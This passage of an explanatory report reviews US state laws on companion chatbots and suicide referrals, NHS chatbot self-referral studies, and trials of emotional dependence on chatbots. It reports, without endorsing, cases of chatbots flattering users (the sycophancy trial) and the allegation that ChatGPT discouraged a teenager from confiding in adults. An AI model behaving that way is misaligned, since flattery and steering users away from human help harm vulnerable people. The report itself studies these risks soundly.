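SB 243 covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how its maker markets it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for more than that. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), describes ChatGPT and Gemini as models that "can also be companion chatbots". The law firm ZwillGen also thinks the definition is presumably aimed at most general-purpose language models. ChatGPT seems to fit the wording, though a court could disagree.

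New York's definition is narrower. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must meet all three conditions. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

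It is unclear whether New York's 2025 law covers ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. ChatGPT can remember users and discuss their private lives, but OpenAI could argue that it is mainly a tool for work and does not ask about feelings unprompted. The state could reply by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

A company's marketing is also a poor guide to what people will disclose. The woman who asked about her tingling hands had opened the chatbot to rewrite a job application, which is the kind of task that New York exempts.

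### What counts as a referral

Both laws require a referral but give little detail on how to make one. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a notification that directs the user to a service such as the 988 helpline. A chatbot could probably comply by giving the number and ending the conversation. Some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed took that kind of reply as rejection. Neither law requires the chatbot to acknowledge what the user said or ask what would make it hard to call.

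Tests by Nepal and colleagues showed that leading chatbots already do what the laws ask when a user is explicit, so the laws are more likely to change smaller companion apps with weaker safeguards. Even there, a company complies even if the user doesn't act on the message, and Varadarajan's survey found no detectable link between such suggestions and contact with a professional.

The laws also don't specify how indirect an expression of suicidal thoughts can be and still count. California requires a referral if the user "expresses" such thoughts, and New York requires reasonable efforts to detect them. If a chatbot missed the warning signs from the man who ends his lease, rehomes his cat and hands over his bank account without mentioning suicide, the company could still argue that it had complied.

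California's reports will provide little evidence of whether referrals work. Companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, but they don't have to report how many users contacted a service or how many referrals were mistaken. A company that showed a helpline number for every alarm in the hypothetical week described earlier would report 11,410 referrals, most of them mistaken. If it then halved its false alarms, it would report far fewer referrals and might look less careful. SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which should rule out the crudest detectors.

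Both laws leave adult users to decide whether to contact anyone. Neither requires a company to have staff read an adult's disclosure or to alert a relative. That suits people who chose a chatbot because they feared judgment or hospitalisation, but it also means nobody has to follow up if a user ignores the crisis line number.

A Californian who sues to enforce the state's law may have to show a court what they told the chatbot, which is a lot to ask of someone who had told nobody else. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, so users don't have to bring a case. New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) directs the penalties to a suicide prevention fund.

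### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York's reminder must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires it at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. If a chatbot gives only the required reminders, someone who confides in it for twenty minutes every night would see the opening message but never the three-hour one.

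One argument for the reminder, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), is that it interrupts the process of becoming emotionally attached. This makes most sense if people become attached because they forget they are talking to a chatbot. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes work by Fraser and colleagues, who write that users often know a chatbot is not a person and still find the contact emotionally meaningful. The committee also quotes Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who thinks human-like design confuses people even when the product reminds them that it isn't real. Ellison and Fraser's team disagree about what users believe, but both give reasons to doubt that a reminder changes much.

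The 2014 USC experiment and the one by Kleinert and colleagues come closest to testing how such a reminder affects disclosure. Together they suggest that it might make a conversation feel safer but also less warm.

Which effect matters more probably depends on why the person is using the chatbot. A reminder that no human is present may relieve someone who is hiding panic attacks from her friends, but it may convince someone who has spent three hours typing about his loneliness that he really is alone. In both experiments, participants learned about their partner beforehand, not partway through a conversation with a chatbot they already relied on, so the results can't show how often a reminder would hurt. Companies could test this by randomly varying the reminder's wording and timing within the legal limits, then comparing what users at risk disclose afterwards.

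The reminder may also give a false impression of privacy. "You are not communicating with a human" is true of ChatGPT even when an OpenAI reviewer later reads the conversation, but a user could easily take it to mean that no human will ever see what they type. Neither 2025 law requires companies to tell users about human review.

### California's stricter rules for minors

In September 2026 California passed a second law, SB 1119, which it called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. He also writes that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives companies a choice. If a company finds a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide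 or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child that it is doing so;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.

An earlier version would have required companies to alert the linked parent within 12 hours whenever the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final version is better for a teenager who is afraid of a parent, and a direct connection to a helpline takes less effort than copying down its number. But a company can now choose not to tell a supportive parent, even if the child never uses the helpline.

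The company must tell parents, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in a case linked to the conversations. It must then keep the relevant chats for at least three years. It must also warn children with linked accounts that it may notify a parent. Warning them is more honest than a surprise alert, but it may lead some of them to say less.

Adam's Law requires companies to turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default and to limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits contain no exception for a child in crisis, so a company would have to work out how to end such a conversation safely. Chatbots also may not discourage children from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. The Raine family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT did something close to this.

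Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors. The repeal has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws do, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, California would apparently not require the three-hour reminder for minors, although the duty to refer users to crisis services would continue.

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill as too prescriptive and burdensome, while some supporters, including the advocacy group Children Now, wanted it to be stronger. The final law delays independent audits until 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, so smaller companion apps may go longest without outside checks.

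### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

New York's governor signed a separate law on minors in October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. This one clearly covers ChatGPT, because the definition in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) includes any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. A tool for work or research is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else.

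The law bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Some bans address obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep secrets from adults who could help. Two others could make it harder to notice when a child is in trouble.

One New York provision prohibits the chatbot from using anything a child said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. If a 16-year-old writes on Monday that she wishes she were dead, and on Wednesday asks how to give away her clothes, a chatbot that cannot use Monday's message may treat Wednesday's as an ordinary question about clothes. OpenAI's safety summaries are designed to connect such messages. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text has no such exception. OpenAI might argue that a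 safety system running in the background is not a companion feature, and the attorney general could clarify the point in regulations.

The other prohibits unprompted questions or comments about a child's emotions that go beyond a direct response. This should make it harder for a companion app to draw a lonely teenager into intimacy. But when a user hints at distress while asking about something else, the most useful reply may be to ask how they are. Chatbots in Peart's experiment tended to miss scattered signs of distress, and a cautious company might now train them to ask even less often.

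Justine Gluck, of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, raised a similar concern in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), saying the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State argued that the law would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. More than 300 mental health practitioners in the state supported the law, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it.

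The law also affects adults, because companies must withhold the banned features from anyone whose age they have not checked. An adult who wants a chatbot to remember last week's conversation about panic attacks would first have to show that they are not a child, and saying so is not enough. Companies must offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and must delete the age data afterwards. Even so, some people who came for privacy may leave when they reach an age check.

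### Illinois and the limits of regulating therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, instead prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but cannot let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

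The argument for the law is that people who seek therapy should see someone who is trained and answers to a regulator. Critics of this kind of restriction worry that people who cannot afford a therapist or face a long wait may lose a cheap alternative. The act applies only to products that count as therapy, so it could keep an app that advertises AI therapy out of the state while leaving people free to confide in a general-purpose chatbot. It does not prescribe what that chatbot must do if they mention suicide.

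California has since added a similar restriction for children. Under Adam's Law, companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. It could be hard to tell which replies the law restricts. If a teenager describes a racing heart and tingling hands, naming panic attacks as a possible cause might help them recognise the problem, but a cautious company might treat it as a diagnosis.

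### Enforcement and the federal government

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, promised to enforce the 2025 law when it took effect, WSHU (2025) reported. States can also act without chatbot-specific laws. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used general consumer protection law, which lets them challenge what a company told parents about safety without first proving that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

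Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to do so. For now, a chatbot's legal duties to a suicidal user depend partly on where that user lives. Gluck told Levy that other states could copy either California or New York when their legislatures return in 2027. The choice matters at least for memory, because California lets a chatbot use what a child said last week to keep them safe, while New York may not allow this.

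## Whether telling a chatbot leads people to human care

California and New York require crisis referrals, which help only if the user acts on them. A woman who has told a chatbot about her panic attacks may find it easier to tell a doctor afterwards, because she has already put them into words, or she may feel better and tell nobody else. Some of the best evidence that a chatbot can bring people to human care comes from England, where therapy services use one to take referrals.

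### A chatbot that takes referrals

NHS Talking Therapies treats anxiety and depression in England, and people can refer themselves without going through a GP. Many services handle these self-referrals through Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot on their websites. It asks for contact details, checks eligibility, and gives standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and how much the symptoms disrupt daily life. It then attaches a report to the person's health record for the clinician to read before the first appointment. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, the report includes a risk level. If someone reports suicidal intent, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the therapy service.

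In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, Habicht and colleagues compared 14 services using the chatbot Limbic Access with 14 using an ordinary online form. They matched the two groups on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a commentary on the study, gives the totals for the three months before and the three months after the chatbot's launch.

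| | Referrals before | Referrals after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services with the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% |
| Services with an online form | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% |

The published figure for the chatbot services, 15%, is the increase divided by the later total instead of the earlier one. If these services had grown only as fast as the others, they would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals.

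The increase was larger in some minority groups. Referrals of Asian people rose by 39% in the chatbot services and 8% in the others, and referrals of Black people rose by 40% and 4%. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179% in the chatbot services but fell by 5% in the others. Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues' *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* gives an odds ratio of 2.95 for the last comparison (confidence interval 2.07 to 4.21). The interval is wide, probably because the data included few non-binary people, but even its lower end means the odds doubled.

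### Why referrals rose

Some users said they liked the absence of a human, and people from gender minorities mentioned this more often than men and women did. These users may have been less afraid of being judged, but the absence of a human cannot explain why the chatbot services gained more referrals than the others. As Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, the online form did not involve a human either. The comments averaged 51 characters and came only from people who finished the chatbot's questions.

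Sin suggests that the chatbot encouraged people through a long list of questions, some of them painful, and that many would otherwise have abandoned the form. The USC team's virtual interviewer had a similar advantage over the team's anonymous form. If this explanation is right, the chatbot mainly helped people who had already decided to seek help and found the service's website. It may also have affected some people's decision to seek help, since Asian and Black users mentioned more often than white users that the process had made them realise they needed treatment.

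Habicht and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment comparing Limbic Access with a standard form and an interactive chatbot that did not use AI. Participants rated Limbic Access best for user experience, but they were only imagining that they needed a referral.

Being able to avoid the GP may matter more than whether people refer themselves through a chatbot or a form. *Improving access to psychological therapy*, a 2009 evaluation of two pilot services, found that self-referral in Newham, east London, reached different people than GP referral did, long before Limbic Access existed. Black people made up 22.2% of self-referrals and 15.9% of GP referrals. Social phobia, an intense fear of being judged by others, was the diagnosis for 13% of self-referrals and 3% of GP referrals. In interviews for *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual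 and gender minority participants preferred self-referral because it was more anonymous and spared them judgment.

The 2024 study also did not assign services to the chatbot at random. A service that adopted it may have improved its website or advertised more at the same time. Matching services on earlier figures cannot rule this out. Three months is too short to show whether the increase lasted.

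### From referral to treatment

Many people who are referred never start therapy. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that 1.8 million people were referred to NHS Talking Therapies in 2023, but only 1.2 million attended a first session, which is an assessment, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second. If the roughly 3,500 extra referrals followed the same pattern, about 2,300 people would have attended an assessment and fewer than 1,400 would have gone on to see their therapist. People who needed encouragement to finish a form might drop out more often. Sin warns that more referrals could move the bottleneck to a later stage of care. Habicht and colleagues found no significant effect on waiting times, but they looked only at the same three months.

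Later evaluations have done little to close this gap. In July 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, published *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information*. It allows services to use Limbic Access and a rival product from Wysa for three years while the companies collect more evidence. About 40% of Talking Therapies services were using Limbic Access when it was published.

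NICE noted that most of the evidence came from the companies or from published studies whose authors mostly had company ties. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, an earlier study of Limbic Access, states that some of its authors developed and commercialised the product. These ties do not make the referral counts wrong, but independent researchers might have paid more attention to what happened to patients afterwards. In an independent assessment, Fleeman and colleagues found that the evidence was strongest on access and user satisfaction. They found no reports of harm, but also no relevant evidence on whether the chatbots collect accurate information.

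A few studies have followed people further into care. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* examined an AI tool that patients used alongside NHS group therapy. Patients who used it had a dropout rate 23 percentage points lower than a comparison group's. The study was observational, so these patients may have been more committed to begin with.

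Two randomised trials gave chatbots to people who were already waiting for treatment:

- **Eating disorders.** In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, 15 of the 30 people who used a chatbot had started treatment a month later, compared with 14 of the 30 in the control group. When someone starts also depends on the clinic's queue, and a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.
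- **Anxiety and depression.** *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested Wysa's chatbot on people waiting for Talking Therapies in London. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with the chatbot (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). Of the 76 people in the trial, 30 dropped out of contact.

The first trial showed no sign that a chatbot diverted people from treatment, but its participants had already asked for help. People who confide in ChatGPT often have not done so. Varadarajan's survey detected no link between a chatbot suggesting professional help and the user contacting a professional.

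How a chatbot recommends seeking help may affect how people respond. In *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box* (2025), an online experiment with 374 people, a chatbot recommended seeking help for depressive symptoms. People trusted it more when it explained that its algorithms drew heavily on human knowledge, and those who trusted it more had more positive attitudes toward seeking help. The experiment did not measure whether anyone sought help.

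### Introducing a doctor after three weeks

Limbic Access serves people who have sought therapy. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes an experiment with people who had not. The experiment, first published by Lee, Yamashita and Huang in 2020, tested whether a chatbot that participants had got to know could lead them to confide in a professional.

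For four weeks, 47 students in Japan chatted with a bot for seven to ten minutes a day. It asked about their mood and their day, and every other day for the first three weeks it also asked sensitive questions, such as whether they had disappointed their family. The researchers varied the small talk in between. One group had none. The chatbot told the second group a little about its supposed life, and told the third about invented deep feelings and past experiences.

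After three weeks the chatbot introduced a psychiatrist, Dr. Yamamoto. It showed the students their earlier answers to the sensitive questions and asked whether they would share them with him. They could edit or withhold any answer.

| | No small talk | Chatbot revealed a little | Chatbot revealed a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shared with the doctor | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Answers cut down first | 19% | 8% | 6% |
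| Answers expanded or clarified first | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Trust in the doctor (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The chatbot's self-disclosure made almost no difference to how many answers students shared, but it affected what the answers contained. People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and one student felt responsible for answering seriously because the chatbot had shared so much detail. Students who heard the most about its "life" revealed more of their thoughts and feelings when answering the sensitive questions than those who had no small talk. They also seem to have removed less from their answers before the doctor saw them, although with about 16 students in each group, a few people could account for that difference.

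The third group may also have trusted the doctor more because he was already familiar. Their chatbot had mentioned and praised Dr. Yamamoto in its stories for weeks before introducing him. Lee acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this familiarity from that of the chatbot's self-disclosure.

The sharing rate of over 90% is also a poor guide to what users of commercial chatbots would do. The students knew from the start that the research team would read their conversations, so letting a doctor see them was a smaller step than it would be for someone who thought nobody was reading. They were paid, none had an urgent mental health problem, and they never met the doctor. More than 80% said sensitive questions were easier to discuss with the chatbot than with a human.

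Some of the cuts removed what a clinician would most want to know. One student had told the chatbot that she found it hard to communicate with her parents and did not know whether to tell them her worries. In the version she shared, she said only that she had not lived with them until she was six and did not feel close to them.

Six students in the third group were surprised when the chatbot asked them to share their answers. One felt offended at first because she had thought the conversation was "only between the chatbot and me" and had told it many secrets. The researchers had deliberately not mentioned the doctor in the instructions so that students would not hold back. If a company did the same, its customers would be sharing secrets under a false impression.

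Telling people in advance that a doctor is involved might not make them much more guarded. In the fourth week, when the students knew about the doctor, their daily journal entries were about as revealing as before. This is limited evidence, because the study had no comparison group that continued without a doctor, and the students had already had three weeks to get used to the chatbot.

### Telling a chatbot and nobody else

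Chen and colleagues argue that researchers often treat greater disclosure to AI as a sign that stigma has fallen, when it may only show that people have found a safer listener. Someone can describe their depression to a chatbot in full and still hide it from their doctor, family and employer. In the psychological model they draw on, disclosure is a continuing process that depends on what a person hopes to achieve, who is listening, and how that listener responds. A user may therefore learn little from a chatbot's kind reply about how a relative would react.

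This is why Chen and colleagues describe most chatbots as stigma buffers. A buffer can be valuable to someone who would otherwise tell nobody, but it may also remove a chance to learn, as participants in Shi's experiments did, that people are less judgmental than expected.

Researchers have also built chatbots to change attitudes toward mental illness. The ones that Chen and colleagues discuss use education, exercises in taking another person's perspective, or simulated contact with someone who has a mental illness. One study had users look after a vulnerable bot. Across these studies, participants became less inclined to blame, fear or avoid people with a mental illness, and more willing to help them.

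These chatbots mostly target public stigma, whereas confiding in ChatGPT is a way to avoid it. The woman with panic attacks might benefit more if her manager used one of these chatbots than if she did, because her manager's attitude is part of what she fears. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and call for studies of whether talking to AI reduces fear of human judgment and leads people to seek help.

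### What a chatbot needs to lead to a person

Limbic Access and the chatbot in Japan both passed users' disclosures to a professional with the users' knowledge. A general-purpose chatbot does not do this when it shows a helpline number.

| | Limbic Access | Chatbot in Japan | Helpline number in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent to share** | The person chooses to make a referral | The student decides answer by answer | Nothing is shared |
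| **What the professional receives** | A report with symptoms and risk level | The student's answers, as edited | Nothing, so the user must start again |
| **Who receives it** | The clinical team of a local service | A doctor introduced by name | Whoever answers the call |
| **What follows** | An assessment, often after a wait | No appointment | A conversation, if the user calls |

With a prepared summary, a person doesn't have to say the hardest things aloud for the first time in front of a stranger. But clinicians and patients told NICE that an AI might select what to present and so steer the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis. Letting users read and correct the summary would reduce that risk, though some would remove important details, as the students did.

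It also helps people to know who will read what they disclose. Some students who withheld answers said that they knew nothing about the doctor, and one would have trusted him only if her best friend had introduced him. A general-purpose chatbot cannot easily name a clinician, but it could at least identify the service that would receive the information and explain what the staff there would do with it.

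The service also needs enough capacity to treat the people a chatbot sends. According to NICE, about 670,000 people a year have an assessment and then a course of treatment with Talking Therapies, around 13% of those with anxiety or depression in the community. If chatbots referred more people and the service had no more therapists, waiting times could increase.

Wysa's consumer app avoids some of this by offering professionals in the same app as the chatbot. *Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care* explains that users can stay anonymous and arrange live text sessions with psychologists who work as coaches. This could suit someone who fears being recognised more than confiding in another person. However, the chatbot is free and the coaching sessions cost money, so people who came because they could not afford a therapist may only use the chatbot.

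A general-purpose chatbot could borrow from these systems without employing any clinicians. After the woman describes her fourth panic attack, it could offer to write a short note for her GP, let her delete the part about avoiding trains, and show her how to book an appointment or refer herself for therapy. The company could make this offer to a random half of users who describe such symptoms, give the rest the usual advice to see a doctor, and ask both groups three months later whether they had spoken to anyone.

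## Whether easy disclosure leads to dependence on the chatbot

A chatbot's offer to draft a note to a GP is useful only if the user wants someone else to know. Typing about each panic attack may calm the woman who has them enough to get through the week, and so lead her to put off telling anybody. She could come to rely on the chatbot, either finding it hard to use less or using it in place of other support. This reliance counts as dependence if it harms her.

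The worry is that one step leads to the next:

1. She describes an attack to the chatbot. Nobody looks alarmed, and she owes nobody a favour.
2. She feels better.
3. After the next attack she goes back to the chatbot instead of ringing her sister.
4. Each time, she misses a chance to find out how her sister would have reacted, so she goes on assuming that she would be a burden.

The first three steps could describe any habit that makes someone feel better. The fourth explains why stigma buffering might leave her more isolated, but only if her sister would react better than she expects.

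### What people learn by asking

In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley ran six experiments with 2,118 Americans on what people expect when they ask for help. In one, visitors to a public garden asked either a stranger or the person they had come with to take their photograph. The visitors expected strangers to rate their willingness to help at 7.5 out of 10, but the strangers rated it at 9.0. The gap was smaller for friends, partners and relatives (8.7 expected, 9.3 actual).

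Another experiment comes closer to the fourth step. Pairs of strangers in a laboratory counted letters for a small bonus, and one person in each pair had more pages than they could finish. Before getting help, these people guessed that helping would inconvenience their partner by 4.4 out of 10. Afterward they guessed 3.0, while the helpers rated their own inconvenience at 1.4. Receiving help corrected about half of the error, and someone who never asks for help would miss that correction.

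Zhao and Epley caution that they tested simple requests that helpers could easily meet, such as taking a photograph. A friend who hears about suicidal thoughts, by contrast, may be frightened, lose sleep and worry about the next call. They may be very willing to help and still say something hurtful.

Someone in an unsafe relationship may be right to expect a bad reaction. A man whose partner mocks him, or threatens to mention his depression in a custody dispute, has good reason to expect one. The experiments measured whether people would do a favour, not whether they would later use what they had learned against the person who asked. A chatbot that told him people are usually kinder than expected could put him in danger.

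### A four-week trial with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to track whom people prefer to talk to. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, defined as feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it.

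People with personal topics ended slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything (p = .004), whereas we would expect them to be the most dependent if disclosure led to dependence. They also ended slightly lonelier than that group (p = .02).

More alarmingly, people in the trial who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum. Although the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both chat more and grow lonelier, without either causing the other.

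Even the randomised comparisons may be biased, because the analysis also adjusted for time spent chatting, which the conditions affected. People who could choose their topic chatted for 6.0 minutes a day, against 5.1 for those with personal topics. Comparing only people who chatted for the same time can undo some of the balance that random assignment created. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than that of someone who confides in a chatbot for hours.

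*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and Maes, 2026) reports that after personal conversations with AI, the preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for seeking it from AI rose by 11.6%. This is less reassuring than the result of the questionnaire on dependence. The two results are compatible, because a person can prefer a chatbot without feeling distressed when it is unavailable. The shift fits the third step better than the questionnaire does, though it is only a stated preference.

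### Friendlier chatbots and emotional topics

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" in measured steps. The most relationship-seeking version joked and claimed to have feelings and life experiences, while the least was cold and formal.

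In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

| Average difference in the four-week trial | Friendly chatbot compared with distant one | Emotional topics compared with political ones |
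|---|---|---|
| Reliance (0 to 100) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing (0 to 100) | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Feeling understood (0 to 100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0 to 100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

In Kirk's study, talking about emotions increased reliance more than the chatbot's friendliness did, which supports the proposed mechanism and seems to contradict Fang's result. The comparisons differ, though, because Fang's open-ended group could talk about their feelings, while Kirk's political group had to debate policy. Kirk's measure of reliance also asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and people who had been discussing problems would be more likely to think of that. But the gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the question's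 wording would not explain that growth.

People at first found the friendly chatbot 11 points more engaging than the distant version, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the friendly chatbot's users felt 6.0 points sadder than the distant version's users when the week's conversations ended, and this difference in sadness grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less.

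The researchers found the pattern in 23.0% of participants, but that figure is hard to interpret. They sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so random changes in the ratings would have put roughly a quarter of them in this one. The differences between conditions are more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotions. The study measured "wanting" with a single question about sadness, which is far from a clinical sign of dependence.

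Four weeks with the friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotions ended slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people in the other study, who had only one session. They may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

### Whether chatbots draw people away from others

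The fourth step would be a change in how people see those around them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one, which actively agreed with them. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18).

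In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. If the fourth step begins with a change in feeling, three weeks may be too short for behaviour to follow. Both groups confided in an AI, so the difference in satisfaction came from the sycophantic chatbot's constant agreement.

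Other trials cast doubt on how strongly relief brings people back to a chatbot. According to the University of British Columbia article *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to two weeks of texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot or writing a one-sentence diary entry. The bot did bring relief, improving students' mood more than the diary did. But only texting another student reduced loneliness, and those who had texted a person were the most likely to continue afterwards.

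*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 2025 trial, compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the 183 participants found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. Neither study recruited people who were hiding a mental health problem, so the participants had less reason than such people to prefer a bot.

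The longer-term evidence is more worrying but weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. However, 63% did not return for the second survey, and losing friends for some other reason could both increase a person's chatbot use and lower their well-being. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so even companionship use is not hard for many people to give up.

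### Users who know the risks and stay

Averages can hide the few people whose use becomes a problem. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months studying 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most had started by using them for work or study and gradually moved on to personal matters.

One participant felt no shame with the chatbot but felt judged by people "even though they're not judging". This person seems to have known the fear was mistaken and felt it anyway, so a few kind reactions from friends might not remove it. Another did not want to tire friends with constant complaints, but wished for a person to talk to instead of a bot.

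The clearest account of dependence came from a man who had given up therapy partly because of its cost. He used a chatbot for hours at a time and created a romantic character with it. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, he described the character as "lobotomized", and he could make only a poor copy of it elsewhere.

For most participants, though, the chatbot supplemented their other support rather than replacing it. They used it when they couldn't see a therapist or when a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend. Many knew that it flattered them and that their data might not be private, but they kept using it because the alternatives cost more or were unavailable. Vecchione and colleagues recruited only regular users and excluded anyone in acute distress, so the study shows how reliance can develop but not how often it does.

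*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a sequence much like the first three steps. Users disclosed a problem, received comfort, and then expressed dependence on the chatbot. One user was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

### If the alternative is silence

The argument about missed chances may not apply to that user, because its fourth step requires someone who would have listened. A teenager whose parents would punish him for being depressed, and who has no friends he trusts, loses little by telling a chatbot every night, since he might otherwise tell nobody.

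There is some evidence that such conversations help in the moment. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long experiment, people were less lonely on average after talking to a chatbot than before. But ratings taken just before and after a chat measure immediate relief, which may not last. The Canadian students were no less lonely after two weeks of daily chats. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student study, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and thinks AI companions could still be valuable to someone more isolated.

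None of the trials above set out to recruit people who had nobody else to tell, so they don't show whether relying on a chatbot is better than silence for this group. It probably is in the short run, provided the chatbot handles danger well. It is harder to know what happens once the teenager leaves home and could find someone to confide in, because by then he may have spent years typing his worries without ever practising saying them aloud. Zhao and Epley's results also suggest that some people who think they have nobody may be wrong, and neither they nor the chatbot can easily tell.

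### Safeguards and their evidence

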